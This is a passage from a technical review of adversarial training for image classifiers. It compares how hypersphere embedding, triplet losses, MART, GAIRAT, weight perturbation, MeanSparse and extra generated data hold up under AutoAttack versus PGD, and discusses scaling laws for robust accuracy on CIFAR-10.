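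Only the loss differs between rows of the table. The attack, the number of steps and the two networks stay the same, so the comparison is a clear test of the explanation. HE leads by almost five points when the attack uses cross-entropy on bare cosines, and by at most 0.3 with the other losses. A stronger run of Jitter, with five restarts and 200 steps, left HE ahead by 0.4.

Adding more attack steps would not have revealed the problem, because the extra steps all followed the same poorly chosen direction. Going from PGD-20 to PGD-500 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for Pang and colleagues' HE network and by 2.3 points for their PGD-trained network, so HE looked slightly more trustworthy by this check.

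Logit scale does not explain all of HE's gains. With PGD training, HE still gained 4.3 points against DeepFool and 3.2 points against FAB, which both use differences between logits instead of cross-entropy. But neither was the most damaging attack on the HE network, so these gains may only mean that HE made those two attacks less effective.

The scale could also affect training. In Pang and colleagues' training objective, the attack that generates the training examples also uses cosines without the scale. If their code follows this formula, HE networks learn from weaker adversarial examples than they could, and including the scale in the training attack might improve the networks.

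### ImageNet

The largest reported gains are on ImageNet, where Pang and colleagues added HE to free adversarial training, with a training budget of 4/255 and s = 10:

| Network | Clean, without HE | Clean, with HE | PGD-50, without HE | PGD-50, with HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.28% | 61.83% | 31.39% | 39.85% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.20% | 65.41% | 35.87% | 42.60% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 64.18% | 65.28% | 35.38% | 43.47% |
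| WideResNet-101-2 | 66.15% | 66.37% | 38.23% | 45.04% |

The gains of seven to eight points on ImageNet, with no loss of clean accuracy, were measured only against PGD-10 and PGD-50. If these attacks used bare cosines, as the main CIFAR-10 tests did, the averaging problem would be much worse than on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has a thousand classes. In the earlier example, with 998 other wrong classes instead of eight, the nearest wrong class would get about 0.2% of the weight. With bare cosines, no class could get a probability above 0.8%. The gains may therefore be larger on ImageNet because the attack is weaker there. The small improvements in clean accuracy are probably real, since they do not depend on any attack.

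Pang and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a set of images with ordinary damage such as blur, fog and compression. HE raised average accuracy from 28.2% to 30.0%. The test doesn't use an attack, so the loss can't distort the result, but the gain is barely larger than the one in clean accuracy.

### A baseline for the AutoAttack result

Pang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 networks trained with hypersphere embedding (HE). Accuracy under attack was 53.16% for the WideResNet-34-10 and 53.74% for the WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide. They reported the latter as the best result without extra data. They gave no AutoAttack results for the same networks without HE, so the paper does not show how much HE contributed to these scores.

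RobustBench lists both the HE network and a network of the same size by Rice and colleagues, which uses plain PGD training, stopped early, before its robustness on test images declines. Under AutoAttack, the HE network has 53.74% accuracy and the Rice network 53.42%, a difference of 32 of the 10,000 test images. On clean images, the HE network is slightly less accurate, at 85.14% compared with 85.34%.

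The two networks come from different research groups, whose training settings differ in other ways. A closer baseline comes from much the same group as HE. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with plain PGD training and varied settings that papers often leave unmentioned, such as the strength of weight decay. Both HE networks in the AutoAttack test used a weight decay of 0.0005, so the rows with that value are the relevant ones:

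| Training | Weight decay | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.0001 | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| PGD training | 0.0002 | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| PGD training | 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.26% |
| PGD training, smoother activation function | 0.0005 | 52.70% | 53.64% |
| PGD training with HE | 0.0005 | 53.16% | 53.74% |

At the same weight decay, HE adds 1.0 points on the smaller network and 0.5 on the larger, its best matched results under AutoAttack. Other small changes help nearly as much. A smoother activation function brings the larger network within 0.1 points of HE, and mild label smoothing brings the smaller one to 53.0%.

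Weight decay matters far more than HE. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 adds almost six points on either network. If a paper tested its own method at one value and an older method at another, the reported gain could easily come entirely from the weight decay. When *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* retuned TRADES with the higher weight decay, a WideResNet-34-20 reached 54.39%, more than half a point above HE.

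### Angular regularisers

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*, thought that HE had helped less than it could because the existing training losses made little use of angles. Their method, Angular-AT, sets the margin to zero and adds two penalties to the HE loss:

L + α · (θ′_y)² + β · (1/K) · Σ over i of max over j ≠ i of cos(W_i, W_j)

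Here θ′_y is the angle between an adversarial image's features and the weight vector of its correct class, K is the number of classes, and α and β are 0.55 and 0.48. The first penalty pulls adversarial features towards the correct class. Its pull grows with the angle and is five times as strong at 150 degrees as at 30, while the slope of a cosine is the same at both. This growing pull addresses the same weakness as m-HE. The second penalty pushes each class's weight vector away from the closest other one, which tends to spread the classes evenly over the sphere.

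On a WideResNet-34-10, the full method reached 63.3% accuracy under PGD-500, compared with 51.8% for PGD training. Under AutoAttack, its lead shrank from 11.5 points to 0.9, with scores of 52.7% and 51.8%. Plain TRADES scored slightly higher under AutoAttack, at 53.1%, but its clean accuracy was about two points lower than the full method's.

Fakorede and colleagues also tested the penalties separately:

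| Loss | PGD-500 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| HE loss without a margin | 62.34% | 50.97 ± 0.28% |
| With the feature penalty | 61.52% | 53.10 ± 0.19% |
| With the class-separation penalty | 63.37% | 51.15 ± 0.19% |
| With both | 63.28% | 52.69 ± 0.24% |

The versions' ranking under AutoAttack is almost the reverse of their ranking under PGD-500. The feature penalty looks slightly harmful under PGD, but under AutoAttack it adds 2.1 points to HE without a margin, which is a real improvement. The class-separation penalty does little or nothing under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues kept it because it made up for the feature penalty's drop under PGD, but their AutoAttack results suggest leaving it out.

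With the feature penalty alone, the network also scores 0.9 points higher than the plain PGD-trained WideResNet-34-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, but only 0.1 points higher than the version trained with label smoothing.

### Later comparisons under AutoAttack

The 2023 experiments include HE itself as a baseline, and two studies of unbalanced data have tested its main component. Wu and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have many more images than others. They compared a plain last layer with a cosine layer and margin, essentially the same design as HE. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, later took apart the method that Wu and colleagues had built on it, and tested a cosine layer on top of a loss that corrects for class size. These are the changes in accuracy, in points,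 from adding HE or a cosine layer:

| Comparison | Change under PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-10, PGD training | +3.40 | −0.15 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-10, TRADES | +4.86 | −0.95 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-100, PGD training | +2.91 | −0.34 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-100, TRADES | +2.75 | −0.55 |
| Wu and colleagues, unbalanced CIFAR-10 | +2.43 | +0.30 |
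| Yue and colleagues, unbalanced CIFAR-10 | +2.82 | −1.05 |

Accuracy with HE is two to five points higher under PGD in every case, but lower under AutoAttack in five of the six. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The first row also needs caution because the HE network's clean and PGD-20 accuracies match Pang and colleagues' figures to two decimal places. Fakorede and colleagues may have reused those results instead of training a new network, in which case the settings may differ from those of their baseline.

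Yue and colleagues attribute the gap between PGD and AutoAttack to normalisation, which they say shrinks the gradient too much for PGD to find strong adversarial examples. The averaging that Wu and colleagues describe seems a better explanation, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. Shrinking the gradient therefore doesn't change the step unless a component becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

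Wu and colleagues still preferred the cosine layer because it narrowed the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.2 points to 30.0. But nearly all of that narrowing came from a drop in clean accuracy, from 62.3% to 58.5%.

Weight normalisation should help most on unbalanced data, if Pang and colleagues are right that it stops larger classes from growing longer weight vectors. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a cosine layer without a margin lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.2% to 27.2%. Their complete method, which combines a cosine layer, a loss adjusted for class size, a margin for each class and a TRADES penalty, reached 29.54% when Yue and colleagues retested it. PGD training with the adjusted loss alone reached 29.48% in about half the training time.

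## Which other changes to the training objective have held up?

Several other changes to adversarial training, like hypersphere embedding, produce gains under PGD that shrink or vanish under stronger attacks. The best-supported changes act on the network's weights. Averaging the weights adds about six points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and adversarial weight perturbation adds about three. Giving some training images more influence than others has not produced a gain that holds up under stronger attacks.

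### Changing the representations

Na and colleagues noticed that multi-step adversarial examples transfer well between networks that share a training method. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone one-step adversarial training, using examples made on other networks at a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 55.8% on examples from an ordinary network and 28.5% on examples from a second network trained with the one-step method.

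Cascade training first trains one network on one-step adversarial examples, then runs a multi-step attack against it to generate more examples. It then trains a second network from scratch on those multi-step examples and on one-step examples generated against the second network itself. This requires training two networks but avoids running a multi-step attack at every update.

They also added a penalty, which they call a unified embedding:

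Loss = classification loss + λ₂ · Σ ‖E(x′ᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

E is the vector the network produces just before converting it into probabilities, xᵢ is a clean image and x′ᵢ is its adversarial version. The "bidirectional" form of training moves both vectors towards each other, while the "pivot" form moves only the adversarial vector towards the clean one. Adversarial logit pairing later used a very similar penalty. A larger λ₂ gives more robustness but less clean accuracy, and training diverged when λ₂ was above 0.3. The penalty shrinks all the vectors, so the classes eventually overlap.

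On a 110-layer network, one-step training alone gave 9.2% accuracy under a multi-step attack at 4/255. Adding the pivot penalty raised this to 20.9%, and adding cascade training raised it to 42.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.5%. The full method also raised the worst accuracy under transferred attacks at 16/255 from 27.9% to 63.9%. Ensemble training with the same penalty reached 67.7%.

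Na and colleagues also tested their full method against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which fooled it within 4/255 on 85 of 100 images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* could not reduce the robustness they claimed any further, but notes that PGD training keeps more than 70% accuracy at about the same perturbation size. Cascade training improved on one-step training but is a poor substitute for PGD training.

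Triplet training starts from PGD training, so it had a better chance. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the features of attacked images and found that an attack moves them towards the wrong class, often into the middle of it. Their loss pushes back:

L = cross-entropy(x′) + λ₁ · max(0, D(x′, p) − D(x′, n) + α) + λ₂ · (lengths of the three feature vectors)

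Here x′ is an adversarial image, p is a clean image of the same class and n is a clean image of another class. D is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and α is a margin. If D(x′, p) is 0.3, D(x′, n) is 0.4 and α is 0.2, the middle term is 0.1, so training pulls x′ towards p and away from n. If D(x′, p) stays at 0.3, the term is zero once D(x′, n) reaches 0.5.

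A randomly chosen n is usually already far from x′, so the network learns nothing from it. Mao and colleagues instead search a batch of clean images for the one closest to x′. Searching 500 to 1,000 images worked best, but it increased the time per training step from 1.8 seconds to between 2.7 and 3.6 seconds.

They used the same CIFAR-10 architecture and settings as Mądry and colleagues, which makes the comparison unusually clean:

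| Test at 8/255 | PGD training | Triplet, random n | Triplet, nearest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.1% | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| PGD-20 | 45.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| PGD-20, 20 restarts | 45.2% | 45.6% | 50.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.0% | – | 47.4% |

In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack figures, 3.4 points of the 5.9-point gain remained. With a random n, restarting PGD removed nearly all of the gain. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gain under PGD-20 was only 1.3 points, and clean accuracy fell by almost four points.

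It is unclear how much triplet training would add today. Plain PGD training with a well-chosen weight decay reaches 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on a WideResNet of about the same size, nearly five points above the triplet network.

In a second triplet method, the loss did not make up for a weak training attack. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) measured distances between logits and took the negative example, n, from the class that the network had mistaken the adversarial image for. After training on FGSM-style attacks, including multi-step ones, the networks had almost no robustness to Carlini and Wagner's attack.

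### Giving some images more weight

PGD training counts every adversarial image equally. MART, which Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong even before an attack:

L = BCE(x′) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

BCE is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. Like the one in TRADES, the second term of the loss measures how much the attack changes the network's probabilities, but it is multiplied by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. An image with a probability of 0.2 therefore gets eight times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9 in this term (0.8 versus 0.1).

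*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack results for many published networks. One entry, a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra data, is probably MART and reaches 51.1%, compared with 53.0% for TRADES on the same architecture. Plain PGD training with higher weight decay reaches 52.2%. The settings differ between these networks, so MART may not be harmful, but there is no sign of a gain.

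*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduces GAIRAT, which weights images by how close they seem to be to the boundary between classes. The paper argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all adversarial images, so training should spend that capacity on the images that are easiest to attack. It estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting κ, the number of PGD steps at which the network still classifies the image correctly, out of a maximum of K. The weight is

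w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network misclassifies before the attack has a weight of almost 1. An image that withstands five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that withstands all ten has a weight of about 0.00005, so images the network already handles well have almost no effect on training. The step count comes from the attack that training already runs, so the method adds almost no computation.

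GAIRAT looked very good under PGD. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained it on CIFAR-10 alone and changed one thing about the attack, multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the loss:

| Training (WideResNet-32-10) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.6% | 46.7% | 52.6% |
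| GAIRAT | 85.5% | 53.8% | 43.9% |

The multiplication can't change any prediction. It weakened the attack on the PGD-trained network, as expected from a vanishing gradient, but made the attack on GAIRAT ten points stronger. If we take the lower accuracy for each network, GAIRAT is 2.8 points less robust than the PGD training it was meant to improve.

This looks like the weakness that inflated hypersphere embedding's PGD scores. Training on an image with almost no weight does little to raise the network's confidence, so the logits probably stay close together and the attack pushes toward all the wrong classes at once. Hitaj and colleagues note that even a 200-step attack with very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

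They did not run AutoAttack on this network. The original GAIRAT network, which was trained with extra images, has about 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 59.5% for an earlier network that used the same extra images without the reweighting, so the reweighting seems not to have improved robustness there either.

GAIRAT's premise may also be wrong. It puts most of its weight on images very close to the decision boundary, but Wang, Ye and colleagues' experiments in *Robust Alignment* suggest that these images matter least for robustness.

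Friendly adversarial training, which GAIRAT can build on, stops PGD once the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later, instead of searching for the highest loss. In the figures that Hitaj and colleagues reproduce, its clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher than that of PGD training, and its accuracy under PGD-20 was the same.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first large cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained network was an extreme case, doing far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on test images usually holds steady long after the network has fitted the training images.

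The simplest remedy is early stopping. The training program sets aside some images, attacks them after each pass over the data, and keeps the weights from the pass with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues argued that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the newer methods of the time. AutoAttack lowered their main result from 58% to 53.4% robust accuracy. Their argument held up better, because the original TRADES network has 53.1% under AutoAttack, although that network is narrower.

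Weight averaging keeps training to the end but smooths the result. After each update, the program computes

θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ

where θ is the current weights, θ̄ is the average and τ is slightly below 1. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates. The finished model uses θ̄, and the training itself does not change.

In Pan and Yao's comparison, PGD training with averaging scored about six points higher under AutoAttack than the version listed without it, and took 1% longer. Stopping training early would probably bring some of the same gain.

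Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, attacks the weights as well as the images:

min over w of max over v in V of E[ max over x′ of L(f_{w+v}(x′), y) ]

Here w is the weights, v is a change to them, and V is the set of allowed changes, which limits v in each layer to a small fraction of that layer's weights. Each update has four steps:

1. Run PGD to make the adversarial images.
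2. Move the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those images.
3. Compute the weight gradient at this worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and apply that gradient.

Suppose two sets of weights both give a training loss of 0.5, but a slight change to the weights can raise the loss to 0.6 for the first and 2.0 for the second. The two are equally good under the ordinary PGD training objective, but the first is better under AWP's. The hope is that moving from training images to slightly different test images will also raise the loss less when the loss is flat around the weights.

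The extra weight step adds about 3 forward passes' worth of computation to the 23 that ten-step PGD training takes, an increase of 13%. With TRADES, which processes two versions of each image, the increase is about 22%.

Jin and colleagues give these results for adding AWP to TRADES:

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% → 82.3% | 53.8% → 56.2% | 48.6% → 51.7% |
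| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.0% → 85.0% | 56.8% → 59.7% | 52.7% → 56.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 60.4% → 60.3% | 32.1% → 34.0% | 26.9% → 28.5% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP's gain is larger under AutoAttack than under PGD, the opposite of the pattern with hypersphere embedding. This is good evidence that AWP makes networks more robust instead of making PGD less effective. The 56.2% is also higher than the 54.4% that TRADES reached with retuned weight decay on a network twice as wide, so better settings alone are unlikely to explain the result.

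### How much comes from ordinary settings?

The gain of almost six points in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* suggests that weight decay can matter more than the choice of method. Pang and colleagues warn in the paper that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, enough to cancel the improvement from a new method.

The original TRADES network has 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, nine points more than the original PGD-trained network, which is about the same size and has 44.0%. When Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-20 with each method and a weight decay of 0.0005, the results were 54.4% for TRADES and 53.3% for PGD training. About eight of the nine points seem to come from the training settings, including when training stopped, and only about one from the TRADES loss.

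This means that a gain of a point or two over somebody else's published baseline is very weak evidence for a new loss. TRADES still has a use, though, because it gives control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### S²O

Jin and colleagues treat the weights as random variables and ask how strongly they vary together. They prove an upper limit on a network's robust error on new data, and the limit depends partly on the correlations between weights. Computing those correlations during training would be too slow, so S²O penalises a stand-in that it can get from the inputs to the last layer:

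Loss = adversarial loss + α · ( ‖A(x)‖² + ‖A(x′)‖² )

The method computes A by averaging the products of every pair of inputs to the layer over a batch, inverting the resulting matrix, and rescaling it so that the diagonal entries are 1. The penalty is the sum of A's squared entries. For two unrelated inputs, the penalty is 2, the minimum. If each input has an average square of 1 and their average product is 0.8, the off-diagonal entries become −0.8 and the penalty rises to 3.28. The penalty therefore discourages inputs that duplicate one another. It adds 19% to the time per pass, or 10% if it uses only the adversarial images.

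On a ResNet-18 with PGD training, S²O raised accuracy from 52.8% to 55.1% under PGD-20 and from 47.1% to 48.3% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points. On a WideResNet trained with TRADES, S²O raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points. When TRADES already used AWP, S²O raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.5 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.3 points.

Tuning the penalty's strength, α, with PGD alone could easily lead to a value that makes the network less robust. At α = 0.1, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank from 9.6 points to 6.4. At α = 0.3, the gap shrank to 5.1 points and accuracy under PGD-20 was still higher than with plain PGD training, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.6 points lower.

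Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned a published network with S²O for five more passes, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.0% to 61.4%. They did not compare it with a network that got five more passes without the penalty, so the extra training could explain the difference.

Jin and colleagues did not test S²O against an attack designed specifically for it. They tried transferred examples and an attack meant for defences with non-differentiable parts. S²O has no such parts, and the second attack left 78.9% accuracy where PGD-20 left 55.1%, so it is not a useful test of S²O. The lack of a tailored attack matters less than it would for some defences, because S²O changes only the training and leaves an ordinary network, the kind on which AutoAttack usually works well.

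### MeanSparse

MeanSparse needs more suspicion, because it changes the finished network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take an adversarially trained network, freeze its weights, and insert an operation before every activation function:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and otherwise a

Here a is a value in one channel of the network, and μ and σ are that channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images. With μ = 0.50, σ = 0.20 and α = 0.25, the operation replaces every value from 0.45 to 0.55 with 0.50 and leaves 0.58 unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information, so removing that variation hurts an attacker more than the classifier.

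The method needs one pass over the training images to measure the means and deviations, and a search for the best α. It raised the accuracy of the leading RobustBench models under AutoAttack by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 (to 75.28%), 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 (to 44.78%) and 2.6 points on ImageNet (to 62.12%). Clean accuracy hardly changed. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so differences in training cannot explain the gains. Bunzel lists the CIFAR-10 network as the most robust in the 2026 comparison.

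Some of the measured robustness may come from gradient masking. The output is constant inside the blocked range, so the gradient there is exactly zero. Amini and colleagues say this hinders training with the operation in place, and it hinders gradient-based attacks for the same reason. They also search for the α with the highest measured robustness, which could favour values that mask the gradient well. AutoAttack's Square attack provides some reassurance because it does not use gradients, but against adversarially trained networks it is usually much weaker than the gradient attacks.

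A natural adaptive attack would ignore the MeanSparse operation when computing gradients. Amini and colleagues built an adaptive attack stronger than 50-step PGD and report that MeanSparse still gave a significant improvement. The gain is therefore more likely than not to be real, but its size is less certain because a slightly better attack could remove 1.6 points.

The table below compares the methods. Costs are relative to the same training without the change, and gains are in percentage points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 unless otherwise noted.

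| Method | Change | Added cost | Matched AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade training with unified embedding | Examples from an earlier network; similar outputs for clean and altered images | Training a second network | No AutoAttack result; far below PGD training |
| Triplet loss (Mao and colleagues) | Features closer to the correct class than to the nearest wrong one | 50–100% more time per step | +3.4, with older settings |
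| MART | More weight on images the network gets wrong | About 13% | None visible; settings not matched |
| GAIRAT | More weight on images that are easy to attack | Almost none | No matched result; −2.8 under rescaled PGD |
| Early stopping | Keeps the most robust weights from training | Attacks on held-out images | Original comparison used PGD |
| Weight averaging | Uses a running average of the weights | About 1% | About +6 over the final weights |
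| AWP | Trains against small changes to the weights | About 13–22% | +3.1 to +3.5 with TRADES |
| Higher weight decay | Keeps the weights smaller | None | +5.7 to +5.8 |
| S²O | Discourages overlapping inputs to the last layer | 19% | +1.2 with PGD training; −0.3 to +1.4 with TRADES variants |
| MeanSparse | Replaces values near the mean after training | One pass over the data and a search for α | +1.6 |

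## What do larger models and more data buy?

On CIFAR-10, extra training images have raised robust accuracy more than any change to the training objective. A WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone in 2020 reached 57.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2023, the same architecture reached 70.7% with 50 million additional generated images. Larger networks also help, mostly when they are trained on more data. The returns diminish quickly, though, and the best available estimate is that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation.

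### Why robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs many more. The two classes have opposite means, and each input is its class's mean plus random noise.

Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. The simplest classifier uses a single labelled example as its weights. For a new input of the same class, the score averages 10,000 with a typical error of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

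But most of each weight is noise, which an attacker can exploit. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700, so an attacker who can change every input value by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can lower the score by about 20,350 and reverse nearly every answer. Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise in the weights to 0.5 and the sum of their absolute values to about 10,100. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, which is not enough to reverse the answer.

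In the general result, the noise grows with the fourth root of d, the number of input values, and the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second problem, where every value is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each value needs no extra examples. This is consistent with results on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white and robustness is unusually easy to achieve.

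Real photographs look more like the first problem. When Schmidt and colleagues used PGD training on CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before robust accuracy did.

In simple models, more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models before eventually narrowing it, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) extends this work to the robust model's own clean accuracy, which more data can lower in some cases. On the image datasets below, however, more data has raised both clean and robust accuracy.

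### Unlabelled photographs

Labelling images is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the extra examples in Schmidt and colleagues' first problem do not need labels. A few labelled examples give an ordinary classifier that is accurate enough to label the rest. Their method for neural networks follows the same plan:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
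2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled images, which nobody has attacked, so its lack of robustness does no harm.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10's creators had drawn on. Most of its images fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the 50,000 most suitable images for each class.

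Compared with the original TRADES network, the network trained with these 500,000 images raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7% and accuracy under the paper's strongest PGD attack from 55.4% to 62.5%. Under AutoAttack, the new network scores 59.5% and the TRADES network 53.1%, so the gain shrinks only from 7.1 to 6.4 points. Few changes to the loss have kept as much of their gain under AutoAttack. Ordinary training on the same extra images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness.

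On SVHN, adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using their true labels as well raised it only slightly further, to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written at the same time, also used Tiny Images to improve robustness on CIFAR-10.

Carmon and colleagues also found that the method still brought noticeable gains when half the extra images were irrelevant. With 8,000 labels, it beat fully supervised training with 50,000 labels. The first 100,000 extra images gave roughly half the gain of all 500,000, an early sign of diminishing returns.

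### Generated images

Suitable photographs eventually run out, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce as many similar images as researchers have time to generate.

The networks below all have the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, or 267 million weights. The accuracies come from the list that Croce and colleagues maintain for RobustBench:

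| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra real photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a newer generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The last row comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which used a newer diffusion model called EDM. EDM produces more realistic images than the model behind the 2021 results, and it gave 4.6 points more robustness with half as many images. A hundredfold increase in images from the older model was accompanied by a gain of only 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because the rows come from different papers with different training settings.

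Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied only the mix of real and generated training images. Their network had 56.9% accuracy under PGD-40 when trained on real CIFAR-10 images alone, 73.6% with generated images alone, and 73.8% when nine tenths were generated. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. The real images add little once the network has 50 million generated ones. The gain from generated images is probably larger than a WideResNet would get, because vision transformers tend to overfit small datasets.

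### A scaling law for adversarial training

Kurakin and colleagues suspected in 2016 that robust networks need to be larger. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how much larger networks, more images and better images help. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator set-ups of different quality.

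They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and 0 would be a perfect match. Their seven set-ups ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. They then fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grows, and E′ remains however large both become. Image quality changes the last two terms:

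B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The other fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Lower-quality images raise the loss that scaling cannot remove, and adding more images then reduces the loss by less.

For a network with 366 million weights, trained on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three loss terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, for a total of 0.70. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with the linear formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, which gives about 74%. Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger would take a hundred times the computation and, by the same formulas, add only about four percentage points.

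The formula also gives the best split of a computing budget between network size and number of images. With good images, the best network size grows as the budget to the power 0.48, and the best number of images grows as the budget to the power 0.52. Ten times the computation should therefore go into a network about three times as large and a little over three times as many images. Researchers have found a similar balance for language models. Another fit, for the worst images, puts much more of the budget into the network, because additional bad images help little.

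By this standard, the 2023 network was too large for its data. With about the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than the larger network. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile if many people will use the finished model.

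Their largest run used 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images with some real ones mixed in. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. A smaller run without real images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

The ceiling near 90% comes from removing the first two terms and setting FID to 0, which leaves a loss of 0.48 and an accuracy of 89.8%. This assumes an unlimited supply of perfect CIFAR-10 images. The same calculation gives about 84% for the best generator in the experiments, which has an FID of 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, which leaves a loss of 0.52 for perfect images and would put the ceiling at about 87%.

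They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Their record run took a little over 10^21 operations. The estimate extends a curve almost a billionfold past the data, so the exact number means little, and it applies to one family of networks and one training method. But the curve is already flat enough at the largest measured runs that adding compute alone looks like a poor way to reach human performance.

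### Images that no longer fit their labels

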